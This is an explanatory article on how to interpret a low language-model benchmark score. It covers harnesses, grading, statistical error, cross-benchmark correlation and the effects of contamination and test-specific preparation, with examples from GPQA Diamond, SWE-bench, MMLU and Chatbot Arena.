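# How much a low score on one benchmark says about a language model

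## What a benchmark score is and what a low one can mean

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers, developers and buyers use benchmarks to compare language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A score is not always a reliable measure of how good a model is, though many readers treat it as one. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that in June 2026 Claude Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th on a test of graduate science once the testers counted its refusals to answer as failures. The model, made by the AI company Anthropic, ranked first on broad indices at the time, and the questions had not changed. It therefore helps to know how a score is produced before deciding how much to infer from a low one.

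### How a score is made

GPQA Diamond, the science test in question, has 198 items, each with four answer choices. An item is one question or task. One item asks which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell two short-lived quantum states apart. The model gets each question through a harness, which is the set of prompts, tools, limits and code that a tester uses to run a model on a test. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a ranking of 138 models by an independent testing company, uses a harness that prompts the model to reason step by step and then give one letter in a fixed phrase.

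The tester also picks the settings, including the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word, and the amount of reasoning the model may do before the harness cuts it off. A grader then marks each reply. For GPQA Diamond, the grader is a line of code that searches the reply for the fixed phrase and compares the letter with the answer key. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0, including a correct answer in the wrong format. The score is the average over the 198 items.

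Testers do not agree on these choices. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares four public programs for running GPQA Diamond. Each gives the model different instructions, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. Epoch AI then varied the prompt and the temperature for one open model and got averages between 74% and 80%, a spread that could be noise on a test of 198 questions. So on a plain question-and-answer test, with a modern model, the wording of the prompt usually matters little.

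The harness matters much more when the model works as an agent, taking many steps and using tools. GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the programming tasks in the SWE-bench Lite benchmark with an early harness and 28.3% with a better one, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. *Understanding AI Benchmarks*, a guide to the scores in launch announcements, describes a score as a function of the model, settings, harness and scoring. Its author bets that small changes to each of the four would reorder the top five on most benchmarks.

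Five benchmarks come up constantly in arguments about scores:

- GPQA Diamond covers biology, physics and chemistry. Its makers kept only questions that both expert checkers got right and most non-expert checkers got wrong, as *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) recounts. Guessing earns 25%, and GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out.
- SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, which professional developers screened for fairness. The model edits the code, and it passes an item only if hidden tests confirm both that the fix works and that nothing else broke.
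- GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, about 1,000 of them for testing, that take two to eight steps each. A bright middle-school student should be able to solve every one, wrote Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*.
- MMLU has 14,079 four-choice test questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, put expert-level accuracy at about 89.8%, partly by educated guess.
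- Chatbot Arena has no answer key. Visitors to a website type whatever they like, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe how the site turns those votes into a rating.

### Low compared with what?

A score can be low in absolute terms, meaning far below a fixed standard such as full marks or the level of a human expert. It can be low in rank, meaning that many other models did better. Or it can be low compared with the same model's scores on other tests. People often switch between these meanings, although a score can easily be low in one sense and not in another.

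A score can be low compared with human experts without being low compared with other models, and vice versa. When Hendrycks and colleagues first ran MMLU, the best model they tested got 48.9%, about 40 points below their estimate for experts. GPT 5.1 ranks 41st on GPQA Diamond in Vals AI's ranking, but its score of 86.62% is well above the 69.7% that Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, part of a public collection of benchmark code, gives for human experts.

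A model's rank can also fall when the model itself hasn't changed. The Batch reported Fable 5 in second place on GPQA Diamond, with 93.18%. By September 2026, Vals AI ranked it tenth with the same score.

On Chatbot Arena an absolute sense of "low" does not even exist. The site's statistical model, which goes by the name Bradley–Terry, gives every model a number ξ and sets the probability that model A beats model B at

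1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A)).

The formula uses only the difference between the two ratings. Adding 100 to every rating would not change any prediction, so a rating has meaning only relative to other ratings.

Comparing a model's scores across benchmarks takes some care because tests differ so much in difficulty. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), a profile of the model's results, lists a score of 2% on one benchmark and 88.52% on another. The 2% places Fable 5 10th of 64 models and the 88.52% places it 12th of 109, so it does about equally well on both relative to other models. A benchmark where it ranks 20th of 81 is a better candidate for a weak spot than the one where it scored 2%, given that it ranks first of 151 on LegalBench, a set of legal tasks.

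### Bad at what, and for whom?

"Bad" is similarly ambiguous. Someone who calls a model bad may mean that it is less able at most things people ask of it, or only that it is worse at one task. They may also mean that it is less useful to them, which depends on their work, budget and patience as much as on the model.

A low score on GSM8K is direct evidence about a model's ability in school mathematics. Drawing a conclusion about general ability from it requires assuming that models which do badly on this test tend to do badly elsewhere. Judging a model's usefulness requires knowing about the user. For example, Vals AI lists MiniMax-M3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash at the same accuracy on GPQA Diamond, 92.68%, but output costs $1.20 with MiniMax-M3 and $9 with Gemini. MiniMax-M3 is also slower, taking four minutes and 39 seconds compared with Gemini's 28 seconds. MiniMax-M3 is presumably the better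 choice for someone running a large job overnight, but the worse one for someone waiting at a screen.

A model with a given score can also be useful to one user and not to another, depending on how reliable they need it to be. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts. The chance that it succeeds three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. That may be good enough for a programmer who can discard bad attempts, but not for a company that puts the agent in front of customers. Refusals also matter more to some users than to others. A biologist has good reason to care if a model refuses biology questions, while a tax lawyer doesn't.

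### Six ways to get a low score

1. The model is less able, at this task or in general. Most readers assume this one.
2. Chance. The model had an unlucky run, or the test happened to contain questions that did not suit it.
3. Faulty items. The answer key is wrong, the task leaves out something the grader checks, or the grader rejects a good solution. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. The test marked it as a failure.
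4. A poor harness. Epoch AI measured three older models at 13% to 15% on GPQA Diamond, worse than the 25% that blind guessing earns, because they did not put their answers in the required format.
5. Refusals. The model, or a filter in front of it, declines the question, and the tester counts that as wrong.
6. Rivals' inflated scores. Other models may have had the test items in their training data, which goes by the name of contamination, or their developers may have tuned them for this test or published only their best results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) makes a case of this kind about Chatbot Arena.

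These causes do not all produce the same kind of low score. Inflated scores for other models can lower a model's rank but not its percentage on a fixed test, so they can't explain a low absolute score. If 5% of the answer key is wrong, every model loses about five points and the ranking barely changes, unless some models have learned the wrong answers. A faulty test harness or frequent refusals often affect only one model, lowering both its percentage and its rank.

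An extremely low score is a particular reason to suspect a fault in the test. According to Anthropic, a task that a leading model fails on every one of many attempts is usually broken. A score below the guessing rate is a similar sign, since random guessing would do better.

### How much is chance?

Chance is the one cause on the list with a formula. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that the makers could have asked. The quantity of interest is the score the model would get on the whole pool, and the observed score is an estimate of it. When each item counts as right or wrong, a single item has variance s(1 − s), where s is the share of items the model gets right. Averaging over n independent items divides the variance by n. The square root gives the standard error, the typical distance between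 the estimate and the truth:

SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

A score of 93% on GPQA Diamond's 198 items has a standard error of √(0.93 × 0.07 / 198) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. Inspect Evals reports the same standard error for a real run in which Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.9%. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so for a score of 93% it runs from about 89% to 97%.

A low rank means that a model scored below others, but the gap between two scores is noisier than either score alone because both are uncertain. If two models each have a standard error of 1.8 points and the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.6 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 5 points either way. Vals AI's top 16 models on this test all fit within about three points. This is one reason the company has retired the test as saturated, meaning that the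 best models score near the ceiling and can't be reliably told apart.

Treating the runs as independent overstates the uncertainty a little. Two models usually miss many of the same items, so when both take the same test, some of the chance variation cancels out. Miller suggests comparing them item by item. If the correlation between their item scores is 0.5, which is plausible but assumed, the margin of error shrinks from 5 points to about 3.6.

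Longer tests reduce the error more. The same 93% would have a standard error of 1.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, 0.8 on GSM8K and 0.2 on MMLU. Those figures assume that the questions are independent, which is false when several are about the same passage. On DROP, a reading test built that way, Miller found that the true standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence. Averaging repeated runs of the model also helps, but it only removes the variation between runs, not the variation that comes from which questions are on the test.

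These statistical methods are standard, but people who publish leaderboards still ignore much of them. *evalci* (2026) introduces a software library for such comparisons. It reanalysed a public ranking and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant, so being one place lower is often not good evidence that a model is worse.

The standard error covers only chance, though, and not differences in how the test was run. Inspect Evals has GPT-5.1 at 65.2% on GPQA Diamond, with a standard error of 3.4 points, while Vals AI has it at 86.62% on the same 198 questions. That gap of 21 points is too large to be chance, so something in the set-up must have differed. One likely cause is the amount of reasoning, since the Inspect Evals run finished in about two minutes, while Gemini 3 Pro's took 70.

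### The likelihood ratio

How much a low score should change someone's mind depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the score is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Multiplying the odds before seeing the score by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a weaker model would score this low 60% of the time and an equally good model 20% of the time. The ratio is 3, and someone who began at even odds should now think it 75% likely that the model is weaker. Now suppose that refusals and bad harnesses are so common on this test that an equally good model would score this low 50% of the time. The ratio falls to 1.2, and the same score raises the probability from 50% to only about 55%.

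## The case for treating a low score as a warning

The likelihood ratios of 3 and 1.2 in the last section were made up. People who treat a low score as a warning think the real ratio is usually large, because models that do badly on one benchmark tend to do badly on others. They can accept that scores measure quality imprecisely and still expect anyone who dismisses a low score to show why it is misleading.

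### Scores move together

Epoch AI checked this against the results in its public database. For each pair of benchmarks, it ranked the models that had taken both and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. This runs from −1 for opposite orders, through 0 for unrelated ones, to 1 for identical ones. For n models without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose the best of five models on one test comes third on another, and the other four keep their order. The differences are 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0, their squares add up to 6, and ρ is 0.7.

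Across the 17 benchmarks in Epoch's study (Epoch also gives the number as 15), the median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. Every pair had at least five models in common. Epoch sorted the benchmarks into maths, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so a coding score predicts a maths score almost as well as a score on another maths benchmark does.

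If scores are measured in standard deviations from the average model and the two tests' scores follow a joint normal distribution, the best prediction for the second score is the first multiplied by the correlation, 0.73. A model 2 standard deviations below average on one test should be about 1.5 below on the other. The spread around that prediction is √(1 − 0.73²), or 0.68. The second score could therefore easily be anywhere from 2.8 standard deviations below average to just under average, but the chance that it is above average is only about 2%. The first score raises the odds that the model is below average on the second test from even to about 60 to 1, a likelihood ratio of about 60.

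Epoch's second method was principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model. If the tests measured unrelated abilities, this sum, called the first component, would account for only a small share of the variance in scores. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, it accounts for about half. All its weights are positive and fairly even. The twelve largest range from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. If developers had to give up ability in one area to gain it in another, some weights would probably be negative.

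The two methods are closely related. When k tests all have the same correlation r with one another, the first component is simply their average, and its share of the variance is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

Zhu (2026) provides a check in *One Capability or Many?*, which analyzes 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks of a commercial leaderboard. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with a mean correlation of 0.79. From that mean, the formula predicts that the first component explains 81% of the variance, and the actual figure was 79.4%. The leaderboard's operator runs every model through the same harness, so differences in harness can't explain the pattern. Epoch's share may be lower because its data include video and computer-use tests, while Zhu left out the one benchmark with images.

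Other data sets give similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. In a set of human cognitive tests, the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60%, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). By this measure, language models are more consistently good or bad across tests than people are.

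*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) tested how well one score predicts a model's other scores, treating each of 27 models as if it had just come out. A statistical predictor fitted only to older models was given one randomly chosen score of the new model and had to predict the others. The typical error was 9.2 percentage points. It fell to 4.8 with five known scores and 2.6 with ten, though these figures understate the error because the known scores count as predictions with zero error. An error of 9 points is far too large to choose between two leading models, but small enough to tell a leading model from a poor one on many tests.

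### Easy tests as filters

A low score on an old, easy benchmark can still show that a model lacks the basics, even if the benchmark no longer ranks good models. Failing GSM8K's school mathematics problems is alarming because they are easy.

The blog post *State of Benchmarks* argues that benchmarks work better as filters than as rankings, and calculates a minimum score for SWE-bench Verified. Of the benchmark's 500 programming tasks, 194 would take a human less than 15 minutes. A decent coding model should solve at least 75% of those, or about 29% of the whole benchmark (0.75 × 194 / 500), so the post treats a lower score as a sign of a bad coding model. The 75% is a judgement. The resulting minimum is very low by current standards (Claude Opus 4.5 had already scored 80.9%), so mostly small or badly trained models will fall below it.

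An easy test used as a filter gives much stronger evidence when a model fails than when it passes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 98% of competent models and 50% of incompetent ones pass. Passing then has a likelihood ratio of 98/50, or about 2, in favour of competence, while failing has a ratio of 50/2, or 25, against it. So it is consistent to ignore a good score on an easy test and take a bad one seriously.

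The overall score on a benchmark is a crude way to check whether a model lacks basic skills. Two models can both score 50%, one by solving the easy tasks and the other by solving a mix of easy and hard ones. The score on the easy tasks alone is a better check.

How much weight the filter's warning deserves also depends on what else people know about the model. If other results leave only a 1% chance that it is incompetent, a likelihood ratio of 25 raises that chance to about 20%. That justifies looking at the failed answers, but a refusal or a formatting fault is still the more likely explanation. When Claude Fable 5 fell to 94th place on GPQA Diamond, a filter would have raised a false alarm about its scientific ability, though not about its willingness to answer.

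### Order can survive when levels fall

A low score on an old public test can still be a warning even if scores on such tests are inflated, which is another reason critics give for distrusting them. If the inflation affects all models about equally, their order remains informative, and a model near the bottom really is one of the worst.

The best-known evidence comes from an earlier period of machine learning, when researchers competed for years to build the program that most accurately labelled photographs from a collection called ImageNet. They kept reusing the same test images, which gave them plenty of opportunity to fit their programs to those particular images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took 10,000 photographs from the same website and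 a similar period, and hired workers on the same platform to check the labels. The models they tested were 11 to 14 points less accurate on the new test.

The order hardly changed. The models in 64th and 65th place, the bottom two in the table of key results, kept exactly the same ranks. A straight line described the relationship well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%.

By this formula, a model that scores 80% on the old test gets 68.6% on the new one, and a model that scores 60% gets 46.4%. The gap grows from 20 points to about 22, so the weaker model is, if anything, further behind on the new test. If researchers had raised scores mainly by fitting the old images, the later, higher-scoring models should have lost the most, but they lost less than the weaker ones. Recht and colleagues attribute the overall drop to the new photographs being slightly harder.

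Small gaps were less stable. The top model on the old test led the fourth-place model by only 0.4 points, and on the new test the former fourth-place model came first and the former leader came third. The ImageNet results are a reason to take a large deficit seriously, but not a deficit of half a point.

It is less clear how much of this carries over to language models. In *Compass and certificate*, an essay from a Stanford laboratory, Koyejo distinguishes two uses of a benchmark score. Used as a compass, a benchmark can point the right way even if its scores are wrong as absolute levels. Used as a certificate, the score itself has to show that a system is ready for some purpose. Koyejo calls the ImageNet result "a proof of possibility, not a theorem about benchmarks". It covers one kind of stress, a fresh and harder sample of the same task. The ranking of models can break down when a benchmark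 saturates, when models find ways to score without doing the task, or when some developers train for the test more than others. The last is a serious difference from ImageNet, since developers of language models choose their own training data.

Koyejo's distinction also helps explain why a warning can be worth heeding even when it is probably false. A developer who misreads a benchmark loses some training time, but someone who approves a bad model for public use harms its users. Suppose a trial costs $1,000 and deploying a bad model would cost $50,000. If the trial would reliably find the problem, it is worth running whenever the chance that the model is bad exceeds 2%. A low score can therefore justify a trial by raising that chance above 2%, even if the model is probably fine.

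### Models years apart differ on everything

The correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks partly reflects the wide range of models compared, as Epoch AI itself points out. Its data on one benchmark, METR's Time Horizons, run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any test would put those two in the same order, so including both raises the correlation without helping anyone choose between two models from the same month.

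Statisticians call the underlying problem range restriction. Suppose a model's score on test Y is r times its score on test X plus an independent error, with both tests scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The error then has variance 1 − r². Now keep only a group of models whose scores on X have a standard deviation of u instead of 1. The slope r and the error stay the same, but X varies less, so the error makes up more of the variation in Y. The correlation within the group is

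r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

With r = 0.73 and u = 0.4, the formula gives 0.292 / 0.743, or about 0.39. If the group had 0.7 of the full spread, the correlation would be 0.60, and with 0.2 it would be 0.21. These are approximations, because the formula is for ordinary correlations and Epoch's figure is a rank correlation. The value of 0.4 is also just an illustration, and the right value depends on which models are being compared.

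With a correlation of 0.39, a model that scores 2 standard deviations below its group's average on one test should score about 0.8 below average on another, with a remaining standard deviation of 0.92. It has roughly a 20% chance of scoring above average on the second test. The likelihood ratio falls from about 60 to about 4. The strength of the warning therefore depends heavily on the question. The larger ratio is suitable for judging whether an unknown model is years out of date, but a ratio closer to 4 is better for choosing among the best current models.

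Real data show a bigger drop in at least one case. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) studied a public leaderboard of open models. Across all 4,576 models, scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, had a correlation of about +0.5 with scores on MuSR, a reasoning test. They also examined a selection of 188 mostly well-known models. Among the 111 of these that were similar in size, with 14 to 35 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), the correlation was −0.68, so the models that were better at MATH were usually worse at MuSR.

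Range restriction can't be the whole explanation, because the formula never turns a positive correlation negative. Sha and Zhao suspect that the selection of models or differences in training style also played a part, and they warn that the negative sign is specific to this subset. When they adjusted for size across the 3,502 models on the full leaderboard whose size they could determine, the correlation was +0.32, which is probably a fairer guide to what to expect. The correlation between another pair of benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, was at least 0.88 in all seven groups of models they examined, so a low score on one benchmark can still be a warning about another, even among similar models.

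Zhu tried to remove the effect of time by subtracting from each score the part that a model's release date predicts. Before this adjustment, the main factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks shared, and afterwards it accounted for 59.6%. The 15-point drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5 points to a drop of 33. The adjustment also removes real progress, since newer models are usually better. Still, one factor remained dominant afterwards, which is hard to explain if the correlations come only from comparing old models with new ones.

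Krakauer instead analysed each period separately, using four benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% over the next six months, and 64% after September 2024, when developers began to release models that specialise in long reasoning. The samples are too small for this decline to count for much against treating a low score as a warning. The last period has only four models, which can produce at most three components, so the first would explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores were meaningless.

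### "Claudiness"

Epoch's first component leaves about half the variance unexplained. Much of that looks like noise, but the second component, which Epoch AI named "Claudiness", is borderline statistically significant compared with random data of the same shape. Its largest positive weights are on tests in which a model works as an agent, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35). It has negative weights on tests including a video test (−0.35) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude, and the five that score lowest are all from OpenAI.

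Zeng and Papailiopoulos found something similar with 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Four of the top five models on their second factor are versions of Claude, though Llama 4 Maverick, from Meta, is third. The benchmarks match less closely between the two analyses. In this one, coding and long documents are at one end of the factor, and competition mathematics and searching the web as an agent are at the other. Both analyses show that models with similar general capability can have different strengths, and that these differences partly correspond to the developer.

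The significance of a low score therefore depends partly on how the developer's earlier models performed. In Epoch's data, a poor result in advanced mathematics was normal for a Claude model, so it gave little warning about the model's ability as an agent. The same result from a family that usually does well in mathematics would be more surprising, and a stronger reason to suspect that something had gone wrong.

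The extra information is modest, however. Zhu predicted scores on each of four benchmarks of paid work and tool use from scores on the other eleven. A plain average of those eleven explained 77% of the variance, and a version with three factors explained 81%. This gain appeared with the simpler statistical methods, which also fitted best, but the average did better with others. A model can still rank first overall and much lower on a single test. On the leaderboard that Sha and Zhao studied, the model with the best average ranked 441st of 4,576 on MATH, which is still in the top tenth.

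### One deep ability, or work on everything at once?

These correlations don't explain why scores move together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and must be improved separately, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

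In past AI systems, skill at one task has sometimes carried over to others and sometimes not. AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go but could do nothing else. Early language models learned to predict the next word of ordinary web text and then beat specialised programs at many language tasks. Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agents and coding and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

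An experiment by Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gives some support to treating a low score as a warning. They suspected that benchmarks disagree partly because some models have had more practice at certain tasks. For each of 24 benchmarks, they trained 61 models on the same practice material before testing them. Average agreement between benchmarks, measured by Kendall's τ, rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Kendall's τ depends on how many pairs of models two benchmarks put in the same order. Ignoring ties, the share of pairs in the same order rose from 76% to 88%. After the extra training, a single component accounted for 86% of the variance.

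This suggests that models differ mainly in one kind of potential, which unequal preparation hides. The result is good evidence for a deep factor, but it weakens the inference from an ordinary low score, since the model may only have lacked preparation. The experiment also has the range problem, because its models vary 200-fold in size, from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. All of them are far smaller than the leading commercial models.

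People's scores on different mental tests also correlate, and psychologists have argued about why for over a century. Krakauer recounts some explanations that need no single cause. One, from 1916, is that each test draws on a sample of many small abilities, and two tests correlate because their samples overlap. Another is that abilities help one another develop. Either could apply to language models, which also share much of their training text. If the overlap explanation is right, a low score is a warning mainly about tasks that need some of the same abilities.

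Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (August 2026) still lists the cause of the correlations as an open question. One test would be to take an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for and see whether its scores follow general capability. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the models saw in training. But Epoch reports that models have improved at puzzles from a game it keeps secret. Developers are unlikely to have trained models on that game, so at least some ability carries over.

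A low score on one benchmark is some reason to expect low scores on other popular benchmarks, whether or not the model lacks some deep ability, because a developer without the resources to do well on one will often do badly on the rest. The score is a warning about tasks that nobody has trained for, such as working with one company's peculiar internal software, only if there is a deep ability that the model lacks.

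## The case for discounting a low score on an easy or gamed benchmark

A developer may do badly on a benchmark because it lacks resources or because it used them for something else. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a similar argument in *Mark Zuckerberg*, an April 2025 podcast interview, after Patel pointed out that Meta's new model, Llama 4 Maverick, ranked only 35th on Chatbot Arena. Zuckerberg replied that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet "is a great model, and it's not near the top". He said Meta's team had found it fairly easy to tune a version of Maverick that could rank far higher. The version Meta released did not have this tuning.

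If tuning can move a model most of the way up a ranking, a low place may only mean that the developer didn't tune for it. Zuckerberg said that optimising too much for such rankings had misled Meta, because it did not produce the assistant that people used most or liked best.

He was defending his own product, and the argument works only if there is separate evidence that the low-ranked model is good. That makes it much more believable for Sonnet than for Maverick. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* reports the best result at the time on SWE-bench Verified, and the review *Time to welcome Claude 3.7* judged the model the best choice for most purposes. Maverick had less support. Patel also mentioned that two models of the same class, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, seemed to beat it on a number of major benchmarks.

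### The argument in numbers

The case for discounting is a claim about likelihood ratios. The probabilities below are invented to show how it works.

Suppose a weak model has a 0.8 probability of scoring low on a hard held-out test, whose items the developer could not have trained on or tuned for, and a strong model has a 0.1 probability. The likelihood ratio is 8, so a low score moves even odds that the model is weak to 8 to 1, or 89%. On a gamed benchmark, where scores depend heavily on leaked items, tuning or selective reporting, the probabilities might be 0.6 and 0.3. The ratio is then 2, so a low score moves even odds only to 2 to 1, or 67%.

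Gaming changes the probability of a low result for both weak and strong models. If tuning to the benchmark raises the scores of a quarter of the weak models that would have scored low, the probability that a weak model scores low falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The tuned models then rank above some models that weren't tuned this way. If this pushes down two in nine of the strong models that would otherwise have done well, the probability that a strong model ranks low rises from 0.1 to 0.3.

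A ratio of 2 is still evidence, so a discounted score still counts for something. If other results make it 90% likely that a model is strong, the low score on the gamed benchmark raises the chance that it is weak from 10% to 18%. The low score on the held-out test would instead raise it from 10% to 47%, which would be good reason to stop and investigate.

Good scores on such a benchmark should be discounted too, so a developer that dismisses the benchmark when its model does badly can't also advertise it when its model does well. With these numbers, a strong model is 1.75 times as likely as a weak one to avoid a low score on the gamed benchmark (0.7 / 0.4), compared with 4.5 times on the held-out test (0.9 / 0.2).

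Three low scores on gamed benchmarks are probably weaker evidence than one low score on a held-out test. The three factors of 2 would multiply to the held-out test's 8 only if the results were independent. A developer that doesn't tune for one popular benchmark probably doesn't tune for the other two either, so the second and third low scores add less than the first.

### Ability, preparation and noise

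A simple model of a score shows which kinds of gaming matter. Write a model's score on one test as

S = A + P + E,

where A is ability, P is the number of points the model gains from preparation specific to this test, and E is noise. If the three are independent, the variances add up, and the share of the variation between models that comes from ability is

Var(A) / (Var(A) + Var(P) + Var(E)).

Suppose ability, preparation and noise vary independently across models, with standard deviations of 10, 10 and 3 points. Ability then accounts for 100 / (100 + 100 + 9), or 48%, of the variance in scores. On a held-out test, with no differences in preparation, it accounts for 100 / 109, or 92%. If the quantities are also normally distributed, these percentages are the fraction of a model's deficit that we should expect to reflect ability. A model that scores 20 points below average is probably about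 10 points below average in ability if the test allows preparation, and about 18 if the test is held out.

The variance of P is in the formula, but its average is not. The difference between two models' scores is

S₁ − S₂ = (A₁ − A₂) + (P₁ − P₂) + (E₁ − E₂).

If preparation gives every model 15 extra points, the gaps between their scores don't change, and the comparison is as good as before. Preparation distorts the comparison only when it helps some models more than others. The ranking can therefore stay the same even when every score is inflated, as long as the extra points don't push all the models to the maximum score. Inflated scores do distort comparisons with a fixed standard, such as the score of human experts, because the experts didn't get the 15 points.

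Esposito and Zhang (2026) use a similar model in *The Benchmark Ceiling*. They write a score as s = q + ξ + ε/B, where q is the model's quality, ξ is a systematic bias from leaks, tuning and the like, ε is noise, and B is the validity of the benchmark. The variance of scores among models of equal quality is then Var(ξ) + σ²/B², where σ² is the variance of ε. A bias that is the same for every model has zero variance, so it drops out here too. They add B so that the noise grows as a benchmark loses validity.

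Ability and preparation may be correlated. If the richest developers build the most capable models and also prepare them most thoroughly, a low score is a better guide to ability. With a correlation of 0.5, the score accounts for 73% of the variation in ability, rather than 48%. If weaker developers compensate by tuning harder, and the correlation is −0.5, it accounts for only 23%.

If preparation varied more than ability, and the two had a strong enough negative correlation, a low score would be a sign of higher ability. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), Chan writes that among models with similar performance, the one that scores worse might be the better one. His example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Training it to follow instructions lowered its benchmark scores, yet people preferred its answers. Chan still thinks it reasonable to believe that the higher scorer is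 better when the gap is large.

### How unequal preparation is

This matters mainly because developers seem to have prepared their models to different degrees, at least until recently. The best evidence is in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025). It tests 56 base models, which have had only their initial training on large amounts of text, and compares those from before and after November 2023. Around then, developers began to describe practices such as mixing question-and-answer material into the initial training, or choosing the training data by its effect on benchmark scores.

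Newer models might also score higher because developers spent more computation on them, so the comparison had to allow for that. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted the equation

accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where C is the computation spent on training, c is the point at which scores begin to rise above guessing, r is the guessing rate, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The quantity of interest is θ, the advantage of newer models at equal computation. It was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. They then trained every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The advantage fell to half a point on both, which is indistinguishable from zero.

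A further experiment suggests that the extra preparation was practice at multiple choice. On two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had no clear advantage under the usual method, which takes the answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. When the same items appeared in MMLU's format, with four lettered options, newer models led by 12 and 11 points. Their lead on MMLU almost vanished when its items appeared without the lettered options. So the older models scored low on MMLU largely because they were bad at multiple choice, not because they had less knowledge. Pythia models, an older family, scored no better than guessing on MMLU, but after equal practice they were in line with other families trained with similar amounts of computation.

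Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues stress that none of this is cheating. They compare it with the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. A slow time there would not show that a runner from low altitude was slow at home.

Working through 600,000 mathematics problems teaches mathematics as well as the format, so the practice in this experiment may have created ability in the older models where there was little before. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, used a method that is much less likely to do this. They first trained each model on a single problem with its correct answer, which mainly teaches the format. They then had the model attempt each of the benchmark's own questions many times and rewarded it for matching its own most common answer,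 without showing it the answer key for those questions.

Wang and Heckel gave the same short preparation to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, and to several versions that other researchers had improved with further training. In published results, the improved versions led the base model by 27 points on average, though some of that gap may reflect differences in set-up, because the scores came from different papers. After the preparation, the gap almost disappeared. One version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on the outputs of a stronger model, kept its lead. The base model's lower published scores therefore mostly reflected less preparation, except in the comparison with DeepSeek-R1-Distill, where they reflected a real difference in ability.

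These experiments use models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026, because outsiders can't retrain the leading commercial ones. A cruder check for stronger models is to compare their scores on two editions of the same test. AIME is a yearly American mathematics competition for school students, and gleech's *The best Chinese LLMs offer* lists models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 papers. Claude 4 Opus scored 9 points below MiniMax-M1 on the 2024 paper (75.7% against 84.7%), which had been public for longer, but 12 points above it on the 2025 paper (73.3% against 61.0%). A harder paper would lower both scores but would not by itself explain the reversal. However, each paper has only 30 questions, so the gaps amount to about three and four questions, and chance could account for a good part of the change.

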